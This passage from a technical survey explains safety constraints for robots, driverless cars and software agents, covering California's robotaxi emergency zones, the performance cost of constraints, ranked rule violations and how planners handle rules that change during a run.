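The DMV also dropped a requirement that manufacturers state how quickly they would retrieve a stopped car and how many staff they had to do it. Commenters had argued that these figures change with conditions. Manufacturers still have to describe who is responsible for what, but a city can't use that description to predict how long car C will stay in the lane.

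### Breaches and evidence

The DMV can penalize a breach by restricting, suspending or revoking the manufacturer's permit. Restrictions can reduce the number of cars in an area, shrink the territory or hours of service, or require a test driver on board. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice, and a manufacturer that asks within ten days can have a hearing before the order takes effect. If the cars pose an imminent hazard, the DMV can act at once, and the order stays in force while the manufacturer waits for a hearing.

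A manufacturer that sends the direction late plainly breaks the rule, but the consequences are less clear if it sends the direction on time and a car does not follow it. According to the DMV's announcement, cars inside the zone must exit, and violations may lead to restrictions or suspension, "depending on the circumstances". Since the regulation sets no deadline for clearing the zone, the department would probably have to rely on its general power to act against unreasonable risks.

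Enforcement also requires someone to notice violations. SFMTA complained that the DMV relies on manufacturers' own certification that they meet the 30-second standard for answering responders, and wanted monthly figures on actual response times. In its 2025 letter, it had also proposed that a working group of city officials and first responders discuss, among other things, how well manufacturers respond to geofencing messages. The regulations do require quarterly reports on immobilised vehicles, which would probably include car C, but not car B if it took four minutes to leave when it could have taken one.

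Eight days after the California rule took effect, KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, had told robotaxi companies to stop their cars from obstructing first responders and to make the necessary changes by the end of July. Because the warning was national, it does not show that California's zones had failed in their first week.

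The same report describes a recall of nearly 3,900 cars by Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, after a software fault led vehicles into freeway construction zones. Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. This shows that a company can add limits on where its cars drive after they have entered service, although the report does not give the time needed to impose the restriction. A geofencing message would not normally cover planned roadworks, because they are not a sudden emergency. California instead relies on a requirement that manufacturers update their maps as roads change.

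## What safety constraints cost in performance and computation

Driving around the gas leak took car A three extra minutes, and avoiding the rug took the household robot one extra minute. But Agent-C's rules more than doubled one model's success rate in the retail tests. Constraints can worsen or improve results because the plan a real system finds differs from the best possible plan, and because experiments do not always score the objective the planner pursues.

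### Why the best plan cannot improve

Let $V^*(b)$ be the highest expected reward that any policy can earn with an expected safety cost of at most $b$:

$$V^*(b) = \max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le b.$$

Every policy that stays within a budget of 4 also stays within a budget of 5. Lowering the budget therefore only removes policies, so the best remaining policy cannot outperform the original best. The constraint does not reduce performance if the best policy already satisfied it. If no policy satisfies it, $V^*$ is minus infinity by convention. The same argument applies to forbidden states, probability limits and temporal rules, which also only remove policies.

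### Why measured success can still rise

Real planners often choose policies far worse than the best one, so a constraint can improve their performance by blocking mistakes. In Reddy and colleagues' airline tests, most of the extra successes came on tasks where a check had blocked a wrong action. The method of enforcement also affects how many tasks a model completes. Kamath and colleagues enforced the same retail rules on Qwen3-8B in two ways, and the model broke none of them either way. It completed 42.1% of tasks when Agent-C erased and regenerated part of a forbidden call, and 36.5% when Agent-C prompted it again from the start.

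The score may also include something that the planner's objective omits. Kamath and colleagues' success rate, for example, counts only tasks completed without a violation, so it cannot exceed the conformance rate. Without Agent-C, Qwen3-32B followed the retail rules in 37.7% of runs, so its success rate could not have reached the 53.3% it achieved with Agent-C. This score makes sense for a shop that does not want refunds sent to the wrong account. But because runs that break the rules score zero, even a perfect planner would not lower its score by obeying them.

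Enforcement can still lower this score. On the airline tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 35.8% with Agent-C and 38.7% with AgentSpec, a looser monitor under which it broke rules in about a fifth of its runs. The difference is fewer than two of the 50 tasks. DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether each call follows the written policy, caused a much larger loss. It raised Qwen3-32B's retail conformance to 77.1% but cut its success rate from 25.5% to 9.6%, probably by refusing calls that the tasks needed.

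### Separating the costs

Suppose a learner correctly forbids the rug but also wrongly forbids the desk route. The robot goes outside, and the trip takes 4 minutes instead of 2. The owner's rule accounts for one of the extra minutes and the learner's mistake for the other. If the robot also stands still for 10 seconds while it computes, the trip takes 4 minutes 10 seconds.

In general, let $T_0$ be the shortest possible time without the constraint, $T_{\text{true}}$ the shortest under the true constraint, $T_{\text{learned}}$ the shortest under the constraint the robot has learned, and $T$ the time it actually takes. Then

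$$T - T_0 = (T_{\text{true}} - T_0) + (T_{\text{learned}} - T_{\text{true}}) + (T - T_{\text{learned}}).$$

The performance lost when a robot plans with a learned safety constraint has three parts. The first is the loss that even a correct constraint would cause, the second is the loss from the learned constraint being too conservative, and the third comes from computing delays and the planner's own mistakes. The second part can be negative, because a robot whose learned constraint misses part of the forbidden area may save time by driving through it, in which case the shorter trip is a sign of a violation.

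### The marginal price of a constraint

Suppose the owner lets the robot cross the rug with probability at most $p$ on each trip. The robot does best to cross with probability $p$ and otherwise pass the desk, which gives an expected time of

$$2p + 3(1-p) = 3 - p \ \text{minutes}.$$

The price of the constraint is therefore one minute per unit of probability, or 0.6 seconds per percentage point.

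In larger problems, a planner can find this price with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, which charges the policy for exceeding the budget and credits it for staying below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - b).$$

A policy within the budget never incurs a net penalty, so for any $\lambda$ the maximum of $L$ is at least $V^*(b)$. The planner looks for the $\lambda$ that minimizes this upper bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the lowest bound equals $V^*(b)$ if rewards are bounded and some policy satisfies every limit with some margin. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the minimizing $\lambda$ a shadow price, the rate at which the best value would improve as the constraint loosened.

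In the rug example $\lambda$ is 1, the penalty at which the rug and desk routes tied. Because of the tie, the limit $p$, not the penalty, determines how often the robot crosses the rug.

The proof by Paternain and colleagues uses occupancy measures, the discounted visit counts in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's linear program. A policy's reward and safety cost are both sums weighted by these counts. Averaging the counts of two policies gives the counts of a third, whose reward and cost are the averages of theirs. $V^*$ is therefore concave, so each further cut of the same size in the budget lowers the optimal reward by at least as much as the one before.

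For example, suppose the rug route causes 10 units of wear, the desk route 2 and the outside route none, and the owner limits the average wear per trip. Between 10 and 2 units, the robot replaces rug trips with desk trips, and each unit of wear avoided adds an eighth of a minute to the average trip. Below 2 units, it replaces desk trips with outside trips, and each unit avoided adds half a minute. The time added per unit at the current limit, $\lambda$, can therefore understate the effect of a large cut. *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) proves that tightening a limit by $\varepsilon$ reduces performance by at least $\lambda\varepsilon$. At a limit of 8 units, this bound implies that eliminating wear adds at least 1 minute to the average trip, and the actual increase is 1.75 minutes.

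The theorem applies to limits on average wear, so it is consistent with the earlier example in which no penalty worked. In that example, the rug, desk and outside routes caused 10, 6 and 0 units of wear, and the owner allowed at most 6 on each trip. If the owner instead limits the average to 6, the robot can cross the rug on 60% of trips and go outside on the other 40%. Its trips then average 2.8 minutes, which is faster than the desk route, and a penalty of a fifth of a minute per unit of wear makes the rug and outside routes equally good. This mix would break the limit of an owner who meant "never more than 6", because each trip across the rug causes 10 units of wear.

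### How uncertainty enlarges the forbidden region

To guarantee that it obeys an unknown constraint, a planner must avoid every region that could be forbidden given the evidence, even though only one of them actually is.

A small change in the required confidence can close a route. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide has to go down a corridor 120 cm wide, and its estimate of each wall's position has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 cm. To keep the chance of touching a given wall at 5%, the robot must stay about 16 cm from where that wall appears to be. With that margin on both sides, the corridor has 27 cm to spare. Lowering the chance to 0.1% raises the margin to 31 cm on each side, and the robot no longer fits. It must then take the next best route, or fail the task if there isn't one.

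In Chou and colleagues' simulated maze, respecting every possible constraint took nearly five times as much control effort as planning with probabilities. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) reports an even larger loss when rules learned on one task were applied to another. The method draws boxes around the speeds, accelerations and distances to hazards that occur in expert demonstrations, and forbids everything outside the boxes. It then deletes rules that a robot in training rarely breaks, on the grounds that the expert had little reason to enter the regions they forbid.

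A simulated robot had to either reach a goal or push a box to one, avoiding the same kinds of hazard in both tasks. On the goal task, it earned a reward of 13.9 with rules learned from that task and 0.5 with rules learned from pushing. Its safety cost also fell from 27.9 to 4.5, but a robot that hardly attempts its task has few chances to hit anything. Rules learned from the goal task were too lax for the pushing task, where they left the reward at 0.6 and raised the safety cost from 26.2 to 54.5. Baert and colleagues had better results when they moved rules between two types of robot doing the same task.

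### How rules multiply the search

A planner that obeys the fridge rule has to track whether the fridge still needs closing, which doubles the number of states it must consider. With $n$ independent rules of this kind, there are $2^n$ possible combinations of pending duties for each position on the map. In a house with 200 regions, ten rules give 204,800 states, and twenty give about 210 million.

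Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, give the general bound on the size of the graph that the planner searches, which can grow in proportion to the size of the map and exponentially with the total number of operators in the rules.

Checking a finished plan takes far less computation than searching for one. The checker follows a single sequence of actions and can run each rule's automaton separately, so twenty rules need twenty updates per step. RoboGuard and the Safety Chip avoid a large search because a language model proposes the actions, but when they refuse a plan, the model is not guaranteed to find a permitted one.

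Other factors can largely determine how much computation a system needs. For Santos and colleagues' filter, the main factor is the number of variables in the robot's state, and for DynaGuard it is the second language model. With Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard took 494 seconds per ordinary task and used 81 GB of graphics memory, while Agent-C took 480 seconds and used 70 GB.

### What the experiments measured

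| Case | Measured result | Comparison | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues, drone in a maze | Control cost of 1.28 | 6.29 when obeying every possible constraint | Conservatism avoided |
| Srivastava and colleagues, box and rug | No harm when the planner could give up 20% of task value; no solution at 15% | Original policy | Price of the learned limit |
| Wachi and Sui, Mars rover | 81% of the possible reward | Rover with complete knowledge | Exploration and conservatism |
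| Xie and colleagues, pouring arm | 6.9 corrections per success | None | User's effort |
| Santos and colleagues, real robot and caution tape | 26.2 seconds | 17.6 seconds when crossing the area | Price, conservatism and filtering |
| Ravichandran and colleagues, RoboGuard | All ten safe tasks allowed; about 4,330 tokens per check | Same planner unguarded | Wrong refusals and computation |
| Kamath and colleagues, Agent-C | 44% more time per task | Same model unrestricted | Computation and any change in the conversation |

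Nobody has published comparable measurements for California's new emergency zones.

These figures cannot be ranked, even where the units agree, because they use different baselines. Santos and colleagues compare their robot with one that broke the rule, so the extra 8.6 seconds includes the detour needed to obey it. Wachi and Sui compare theirs with a rover that already knows which ground is safe, so their figure excludes unavoidable detours. The same system could show a small performance loss in one of these comparisons and a large one in the other.

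RoboGuard's ten safe tasks are also too few to rule out a moderate rate of wrongful refusals. A guardrail that wrongly refused 26% of safe tasks would still have about a 5% chance of allowing all ten. In Obi and colleagues' larger test, RoboGuard refused about a quarter of the safe commands.

### Spending a fixed allowance on safety

In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) let users set a slack, the most task value they are willing to lose to reduce side effects. The planner first finds the best value for the task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without exceeding the slack. In their example, a robot would take ten times as long to push a box if it avoided a rug. Its user might prefer some dirt on the rug to the delay, but Zhang and colleagues' robot would have to take the detour unless it had permission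 to dirty the rug.

The algorithm finds the least slack that avoids all side effects by solving the task twice, once normally and once with every harmful action disabled, and taking the difference in cost. For the trip to the study, this slack is one minute. If the task has no solution with the harmful actions disabled, the slack is infinite and the user has to choose a value. In simulated box-pushing and driving tasks, the least slack was typically within 15% of the task's cost. When the researchers allowed less slack than this, side effects tended to increase while the task's cost changed little.

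Slack is practical because the user states it in the task's own units and doesn't have to decide, for example, how many minutes it is worth to avoid a given amount of dirt. But the planner will use all of the slack even for a small improvement. In one example, raising the slack from 25% to 50% of the task's cost removes only three units of harm.

The result also depends on how the planner enforces the allowance. In the formulation that Saisubramanian and colleagues build on, the planner permits an action only if it loses at most $(1-\gamma)\delta$ compared with the best action in that state, where $\delta$ is the slack. Losses of that size at every step add up to $\delta$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of one minute, each action may lose three seconds. Taken literally, this rule would stop the robot from choosing the desk route, because that choice loses the full minute in one step, even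 though a limit on the total loss would allow it.

Slack is the amount of task performance a robot may give up to avoid side effects, so the task still takes priority. If the slack is half a minute and going around a rug would take longer than that, the robot crosses the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore restrict the method to harm that is undesirable but not safety-critical.

A planner can also be allowed a small probability of violating a constraint. On the rug, tolerating one crossing in a thousand trips saves an average of only 0.06 seconds. In the corridor, raising the tolerance from 0.1% to 5% reopens the route. Tolerating some risk is therefore most useful when uncertainty would otherwise rule out every good plan. But the risk accumulates over repeated trips. If the errors are independent, a 5% chance of touching a wall on each trip becomes a more than 50% chance of at least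 one touch after 14 trips.

### Breaking the least important rules

The rules sometimes conflict with one another or with the task. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) argues that designers generally cannot guarantee that a system will follow every rule under all conditions, so autonomous systems need a formal way to justify violations. Least-violating planning provides one by ranking the rules.

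In the 2013 method, the robot earns a reward for each rule it satisfies, and the planner maximises the total. With three rules worth 4, 2 and 1, satisfying the first earns more than satisfying the other two together. Doubling the reward at each rank gives the same strict order for any number of rules. A simple planner would search separately for each subset of rules, up to 1,024 times for ten rules. Tůmová and colleagues instead put the rewards on the links of one large graph and search it once, though the graph can still grow exponentially. Ravichandran and colleagues adapted this approach for RoboGuard, where the safety specification always outranks the proposed plan.

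Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013), in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, measure how long a car breaks each rule, because counting broken rules would treat brief and long violations alike. For each rule, they find the least time that would have to be cut from the trip for the rest to obey the rule, and multiply it by the rule's priority. If a parked car blocks the right lane, a plan that spends four seconds in the left lane is better than one that spends six. Travel time matters only when plans have equal violations. The same measure would suit a driverless car that is already inside an emergency zone and can only keep its violation short.

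Reyes Castro and colleagues say that a car should always avoid collisions but may leave its lane when necessary. Their formal problem, however, puts reaching the goal ahead of all the ranked rules. If "do not collide" were the highest-ranked rule and every route involved a collision, the best plan would be the route with the least collision, because staying put would not count as a solution. The designer therefore has to exclude paths with collisions outright instead of including collision avoidance in the ranking.

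*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) ranks traffic rules and solves a series of optimal control problems to satisfy them in order of priority. Its algorithms can evaluate a car's behaviour as well as plan it, which would help an investigator decide whether a violation was justified.

### Should every rule have a price?

A driver taking an injured person to hospital may reasonably exceed the speed limit. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) use such emergencies to argue that machines should learn how people make these trade-offs. They extend Scobee and Sastry's method to learn a finite penalty for each constraint. In their grid world, a straight move carries a penalty of 4 and breaking a constraint carries a penalty of 50. An ideal planner would therefore make up to 12 extra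 straight moves to avoid one violation but would accept the violation rather than make 13, whereas a hard rule would require the detour however long it was.

A planner that may violate a constraint when the benefit outweighs the penalty needs good estimates of both. It will tend to choose violations whose benefits it has overestimated, since those look the most worthwhile. Other people can exploit this by exaggerating the benefit. Demonstrations are a doubtful source for the penalty as well, because a driver's speeding shows how much risk the driver accepts, but not how much is acceptable to the pedestrians who bear much of it.

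These objections are weak for wear on a rug or a few seconds in the wrong lane, because the harm is small and the owner or the traffic authority can decide how much it should count. They are much stronger for collisions and other irreversible harm, which one bad estimate may be enough to cause. But even a hard constraint against such harm does not settle what the robot should do. A slow wheeled robot can usually obey "never collide" by stopping, but a car on a railway crossing cannot, so the designer still has to keep the robot within the safe set.

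## Changing constraints while a plan is running

A new rule can shrink a robot's safe set enough to leave the robot outside it, even if the robot hasn't moved. *Towards Fast and Safety-Guaranteed Trajectory Planning and Tracking for Time-Varying Systems* (2024) describes the general problem. The permitted states change at a finite number of moments, and the planner knows only which states are currently permitted, so it has to replan after each change.

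### Four kinds of change

Someone can add a constraint ("stay off the rug"), tighten one (a speed limit falls from 1 metre per second to 0.5), relax one (the wear allowed on the rug rises from 6 units to 10) or withdraw one altogether. Let $\Pi$ be the set of plans that obey the old rules and $\Pi'$ the set that obey the new ones. Then

$$\Pi' \subseteq \Pi \ \text{ after adding or tightening}, \qquad \Pi \subseteq \Pi' \ \text{ after relaxing or withdrawing}.$$

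Relaxing a constraint leaves the current plan permitted, so the robot can follow it until it finds a better one. *Adaptive Stochastic Predictive Control from Noisy Data* (2024) relies on this property. Its constraint sets, which contain the permitted values, only grow as the controller learns, so a feasible plan still exists even if the controller skips an update. Adding a constraint may rule out the current plan, and may rule out every alternative as well.

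Tightening a constraint usually changes a number in a rule the planner already represents, whereas adding a constraint may require a new variable or sensor. Moving a no-go zone removes one constraint and adds another, so it has the same risks as adding a constraint.

The cases differ in which way their constraints can move:

| Case | Can an update forbid more? | Can an update allow more? |
|---|---|---|
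| Chou and colleagues' belief about obstacles | Yes, after a collision or scan | Yes, after a collision or scan |
| Zhang, Durfee and Singh's questions | No | Yes, with permission |
| SafeMDP's terrain map | No | Yes, after measurements |
| Xie and colleagues' corrections | Yes | Yes, but discarded weights never return |
| Santos and colleagues' spoken bans | Yes | No |
| AnySafe's pictures | Yes, by replacing the picture | Yes, by replacing the picture |
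| RoboGuard's formulas | Yes, when the map changes | Yes, when the map changes |
| California's emergency zones | Yes | Only when the zone expires |

The rover and the household robot that asks questions can only gain permissions, so no update can make their current plans violate a constraint. But the rover can't respond if the ground softens, and the robot can't respond if its owner takes back a permission.

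### How much warning a robot needs

While Santos and colleagues' filter spent 3 seconds updating, their robot could travel 3 metres under the old rule at 1 metre per second, and it then still had to turn or stop. A robot with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. If the update takes $t_u$ seconds, the warning distance is

$$d = v\,t_u + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The simulated robot in Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second. With a 3-second update, the distances are:

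| Speed | Travelled during the update | Stopping distance | Warning distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.5 m | 0.13 m | 1.63 m |
| 1 m/s | 3 m | 0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| 2 m/s | 6 m | 2 m | 8 m |

A robot that is told about a forbidden area less than this distance ahead will enter it if it keeps going straight until the update finishes. The distance travelled during the update equals the braking distance at $v = 2at_u$, which is 6 metres per second here, and exceeds it at lower speeds. The update time should cover everything from the user's first word to the first command that satisfies the new rule, including speech recognition and any network delay.

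An engineer who expects only 2 metres of warning can solve the formula for speed, which gives a limit of about 0.6 metres per second. Alternatively, the robot can brake as soon as it receives a command and compute while standing still. It then needs only half a metre of warning, plus the distance it covers before it reacts. This adds a few seconds per command and works only where stopping is safe.

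### Keeping a way out

A controller is recursively feasible if having a valid plan at one step guarantees it will have one at the next. *Priority-driven Constraints Softening in Safe MPC for Perturbed Systems* (Quan, Jeddi and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated car whose plans are 100 steps long and always end with the car at a standstill. After the car carries out the first step, the remaining 99 are still valid, and the car can stay stopped for the hundredth. The same argument applies at every later step.

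The proof needs an assumption about constraints that the designer does not know in advance. Write such a constraint as $g(x_n,u_n,b_n) \le 0$, where $x_n$ and $u_n$ are the planned state and action at time $n$, and $b_n$ is the predicted position of an obstacle. If $b_{n|k}$ is the prediction made at step $k$, the assumption is

$$g(x_n,u_n,b_{n|k+1}) \le g(x_n,u_n,b_{n|k}).$$

The constraint must not become stricter than predicted. If a pedestrian is a metre closer to the car than expected, some of the remaining 99 planned steps may lead to a collision.

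A plan must also end in a state where the machine can safely remain. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that sets of such states are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems. Many designers instead choose a backup manoeuvre in advance, such as braking, and use a filter to check that it remains available. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of this idea. One, model predictive shielding, simulates the nominal planner's chosen action for one short interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. It permits the action only if this whole trajectory is safe and ends in a safe resting state. Otherwise it starts the backup manoeuvre.

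This filter can be too cautious. Suppose a car has to cross a railway line and its backup is to brake. Near the line, driving on for one more interval and then braking would leave the car on the rails, so the filter stops it before the line every time. A second method, called gatekeeper, searches for the longest time the car can follow its planner before switching to the backup. If its search extends far enough ahead, the car can drive across and brake on the other side. The third, a backup control barrier function, changes the planner's command as little as possible while keeping the backup available.

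Gatekeeper's extra freedom depends on the constraints staying the same while the car crosses the railway line. If someone closes the road beyond the line when the car is halfway over, neither braking nor the approved plan leads to safety. Model predictive shielding would have kept the car off the rails, but the car would never have reached the other side.

A planner can prepare for some changes by assuming the worst case. Kim, Park and colleagues' filter assumes that any place the robot cannot see may hide an obstacle moving at up to 1 metre per second. The backup manoeuvre must avoid all these possible obstacles, so the filter has already allowed for a real one when it appears. A new camera view can still change the hidden regions abruptly. The safety proof then holds only if the robot's current state passes the safety check again, which the proof does not guarantee.

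In the most crowded simulations, robots using the OcclusionCBF filter reached all their destinations in 86% of trials with one motion model and 70% with another, the highest rates among the methods that enforced every constraint strictly. The same approach would not work for spoken rules, because a robot that assumed all the floor around it was about to be banned could not move.

### Repairing the route instead of starting again

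When a change leaves other routes open, the planner has to find the best one quickly. Koenig and Likhachev (2002), in *D\* Lite*, do this by reusing the previous search. Their algorithm works backwards from the goal and stores a distance $g(s)$ for each place $s$ that it considers. It compares this with a second value calculated from the neighbouring places:

$$\text{rhs}(s) = \min_{s'}\,\big[\,c(s,s') + g(s')\,\big],$$

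where $c(s,s')$ is the cost of moving from $s$ to $s'$. If the two values agree everywhere, the stored distances are correct. A change in cost makes them disagree at a few places, and the algorithm puts those in a queue. It handles first the places that could lie on the shortest routes, and stops when nothing left in the queue can affect the robot's route.

In the trip to the study, the rug is 1 minute from the study, and the desk and the outside door are each 2 minutes from it. The kitchen is 1 minute from the rug, 1 from the desk and 2 from the outside door, so its stored distance to the study is 2 minutes, by way of the rug. When the owner bans the rug, every link onto it gets an infinite travel time. The kitchen's second value rises to 3 minutes, by way of the desk, so the algorithm corrects the kitchen's stored distance and leaves those of the desk and the outside door unchanged. The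 link from the rug to the study stays open, so a robot already on the rug can get off.

If a stored distance is too low, the algorithm sets it to infinity before recalculating it. Otherwise, two neighbouring places could each keep an outdated distance calculated from the other's. Lifting the ban lowers the kitchen's second value back to 2, and the algorithm restores the old route. The algorithm finds a shortest route whether a ban is added or lifted, whereas a warm-started safety filter can remain too cautious after a ban ends.

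Koenig and Likhachev tested the algorithm in random terrain that the robot discovered as it moved. Versions that lacked either the reuse or the estimate that focuses the search examined more places, in some tests over seven times as many. According to IDM Lab's *Fast Replanning*, robotics teams have used variants and ideas from this work on a Mars rover and on the car that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles.

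If the robot's own position ends up with an infinite distance, the algorithm has found no route. The algorithm repairs routes between places without accounting for momentum, so a new route may start with a turn that the robot is moving too fast to make. The robot therefore still needs a safety filter or a planner that models its speed.

### Preparing for a family of changes

An engineer who knows what kind of change to expect can do the reachability calculation beforehand. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) treats quantities such as wind strength, turning ability and obstacle size as extra inputs to this calculation. A neural network learns the safety value for every combination of state and extra inputs. When one of these inputs changes during the run, the robot looks up the new value. AnySafe does the same with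 an image as the extra input.

In one of their simulations, a vehicle is avoiding a pursuer when an engine fault halves its maximum turning rate from 5 radians per second to 2.5. The fault puts the vehicle in a state from which the pursuer can force a collision. A filter that receives the new turning rate switches to avoidance immediately and keeps the two apart until the fault clears and the vehicle is safe again. A filter that keeps using the old rate lets the vehicle continue north and starts avoiding the pursuer too late to prevent a collision. Updating the filter can therefore still help after a change has made the state unsafe, because an unsafe state does not make harm certain.

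Training took an hour and a quarter, barely longer than for a single turning rate. However, the method handles only changes the engineer built into it. A filter with an adjustable distance from people can respond to "keep 2 metres away instead of 1", but not to "keep the cup level" if its model leaves out the cup's tilt.

### Handing over from one controller to another

When the whole set of rules changes, the method in *Dynamic update of discrete event controllers* (Nahabedian, Braberman and colleagues, 2020) automatically builds a controller that manages the transition from the old rules to the new ones. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (Zudaire, Nahabedian and Uchitel, 2021) extends the method to drones with recurring tasks, such as patrols and deliveries.

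The method separates the moment when the old rules end, *stopOld*, from the moment when the new ones begin, *startNew*. If $\varphi_S$ stands for the old prohibitions and $\varphi'$ for the new rules, the controller must satisfy

$$\varphi_S \;\mathbf{W}\; \text{stopOld}, \qquad \mathbf{G}\,(\text{startNew} \rightarrow \varphi'),$$

and both events must eventually happen after the new controller takes over. An engineer adds transition requirements that say what may happen in between. The standard requirement is that at least one set of rules is always in force:

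$$\mathbf{G}\,(\neg \text{old rules stopped} \,\vee\, \text{new rules started}).$$

For example, suppose a robot has opened the fridge and is under the earlier rule that it must later close it. An electrician then announces that nobody may touch the fridge. Under Zudaire and colleagues' default, the new controller drops unfinished duties such as "eventually close" as soon as it takes over, though it keeps the old prohibitions until *stopOld*. The engineer can change that default:

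| Transition requirement | What the robot may do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard requirement only | Start the new rule, then stop the old one | The fridge may stay open |
| New rule starts only when no closing is pending | Close the fridge, then change rules | The robot touches the fridge after the announcement |
| New rule starts immediately, and the robot reports the open door | Leave the fridge and tell the electrician | Someone else has to close it |

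Finishing the old duty makes sense if the electrician has not started work, but cancelling it is better if the handle is live. The formulas have no deadline, so "eventually" could allow a slow duty to delay an urgent ban.

Zudaire and colleagues give an example in which a drone must finish its current deliveries before switching to new rules. The drone is carrying two packages and must soon pick up a third when a new rule forbids it to carry three. The new controller delays the change, drops off the first two packages under the old rules, collects the third and then switches to the new delivery routes.

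Sometimes the old and new rules cannot be satisfied at the same time, so the standard requirement has no solution. One example is a drone that patrols one side of an area and must stay out of the other, then receives a new mission that swaps the two. Zudaire and colleagues allow a period when neither set of rules applies, during which the drone may cross only by a specified route. In a real flight with a similar conflict, the controller stopped the old rules while the drone was inside the new no-fly zone and started the new ones after it had left.

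Computing the update controllers took between 1.8 and 36.8 seconds, and the drones continued their old missions in the meantime. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover 184 metres during the longest computation. Each update controller works from any point the old mission might have reached by then, so the drone does not have to wait in one place. But the controller may do anything the requirements permit. In a simulated fire-monitoring flight, the drone spun unnecessarily during the change because no requirement ruled it out.

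### When no plan obeys the new rules

Stopping, the usual response when a planner finds no permitted plan, can prolong a violation. Suppose the front of a car is 4 metres into a 12-metre railway crossing when the warning lights start flashing. The car is 4.5 metres long and moving at 5 metres per second. Braking at 3 metres per second squared would stop it after about 4 metres, still on the rails. Driving on at the same speed would clear the crossing in 2.5 seconds. Both choices break a rule against being on the crossing while the lights flash, but stopping keeps the car there until a train arrives.

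Stopping a software agent partway through a plan can also cause harm. If the agent has cancelled a traveller's old flight and a new spending freeze blocks the replacement, stopping leaves the traveller without a flight. Reserving the new flight before cancelling the old one would have let the agent stop safely between any two steps.

If stopping is unsafe, the planner must be allowed to break a less important constraint. Quan and colleagues let the designer rank the adjustable limits in advance. Their car first relaxes its limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, and then its limit on braking as well. In one simulation, the pedestrian's position suddenly shifted by a metre. Relaxing the jerk limit was not enough, so the car also braked harder than its normal limit allowed, and it stopped in time. About a second later, it needed only the relaxed jerk limit. Carefully tuned penalties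 could produce a similar result but could not guarantee the order in which the limits were relaxed.

Relaxing constraints works only for limits that leave some margin, such as those set for comfort, because software cannot increase the maximum grip of the tyres. If the permitted relaxations are not enough, the published algorithm reports failure and exits. The designer must still specify what the vehicle does then, such as braking as hard as possible.

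A machine that is already inside a forbidden area, such as a driverless car in an emergency zone, needs an exit plan. The planner should look for the route that does the least harm, counting the risk to people nearby as well as the time spent inside, because the shortest way out may pass through a crowd.

Asking is useful when the machine can wait safely for an answer. A wheeled robot in an empty hallway can ask whether the ban on the rug still applies. The car on the railway crossing should get clear before it contacts its operator. The household robot used an irreducible infeasible set to choose its questions. Such a set can also shorten the question, because the person only has to decide which rule in the set to relax.

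### Wrong, conflicting and forgotten updates

Wrongly lifting a restriction can cause the harm it was meant to prevent, while wrongly adding one usually just forces a detour. It therefore makes sense to obey a plausible new restriction before verifying it, but to verify a relaxation before acting on it. However, a false ban can trap a car on a railway crossing, and a forged emergency zone could divert a whole fleet, so restrictions also need a quick check on who sent them.

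The evidence needed to lift a ban depends on why the ban exists. A camera may show that a wet floor has dried, but not that the owner no longer minds the robot crossing the rug. A visitor also should not be able to lift the owner's ban. The robot therefore needs a record of who set each constraint, when and why they set it, how long it lasts, and who may end it.

Santos and colleagues' robot could not use such a record, because it merges every forbidden patch into one map. Suppose a ban on a rug overlaps a ban on a wet floor. If the owner lifts the first, erasing the rug's outline from the map would also open part of the wet floor. The robot can avoid this by storing the patches $F_i$ separately and calculating

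$$F(t) = \bigcup_{i \text{ in force at } t} F_i.$$

Withdrawing the rug ban then removes its patch from the union, and the overlap stays forbidden.

Conflicting instructions raise a similar problem. If one person closes the hallway and another closes the garden, the robot can obey both as long as a third route exists. If one closes the hallway and another reopens it, the robot has to decide which instruction to follow. Comparing the senders' authority first and the time of issue second is safer than following the last message to arrive, which may have been delayed or sent by a visitor. If that doesn't settle it, the robot can treat the hallway as closed and ask, unless it is already in the hallway.

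A permission that expires because nobody renewed it leaves the robot more restricted, but a ban that expires this way, such as one on entering an emergency zone, may let the robot back into danger. Permissions can therefore expire by default with little risk, as long as the robot is not in the middle of using one. Confirmations in Yu and colleagues' NOMOS are an extreme case because each is valid for only one use.

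Bans that never expire accumulate. If a robot receives ten bans a month and the detector misplaces one in twenty, the robot will have about six misplaced bans after a year, along with every ban that has become obsolete. Old temporal rules also slow planning by enlarging the search.

Before a rule takes effect, engineers can catch some errors by replaying old runs against it, as Yu and colleagues did. They can review old rules by planning the robot's usual trips with each rule removed in turn. They can put off reviewing a rule if removing it changes no trip. If removing one shortens the daily trip to the study by a minute, the robot has good reason to ask the owner about it.
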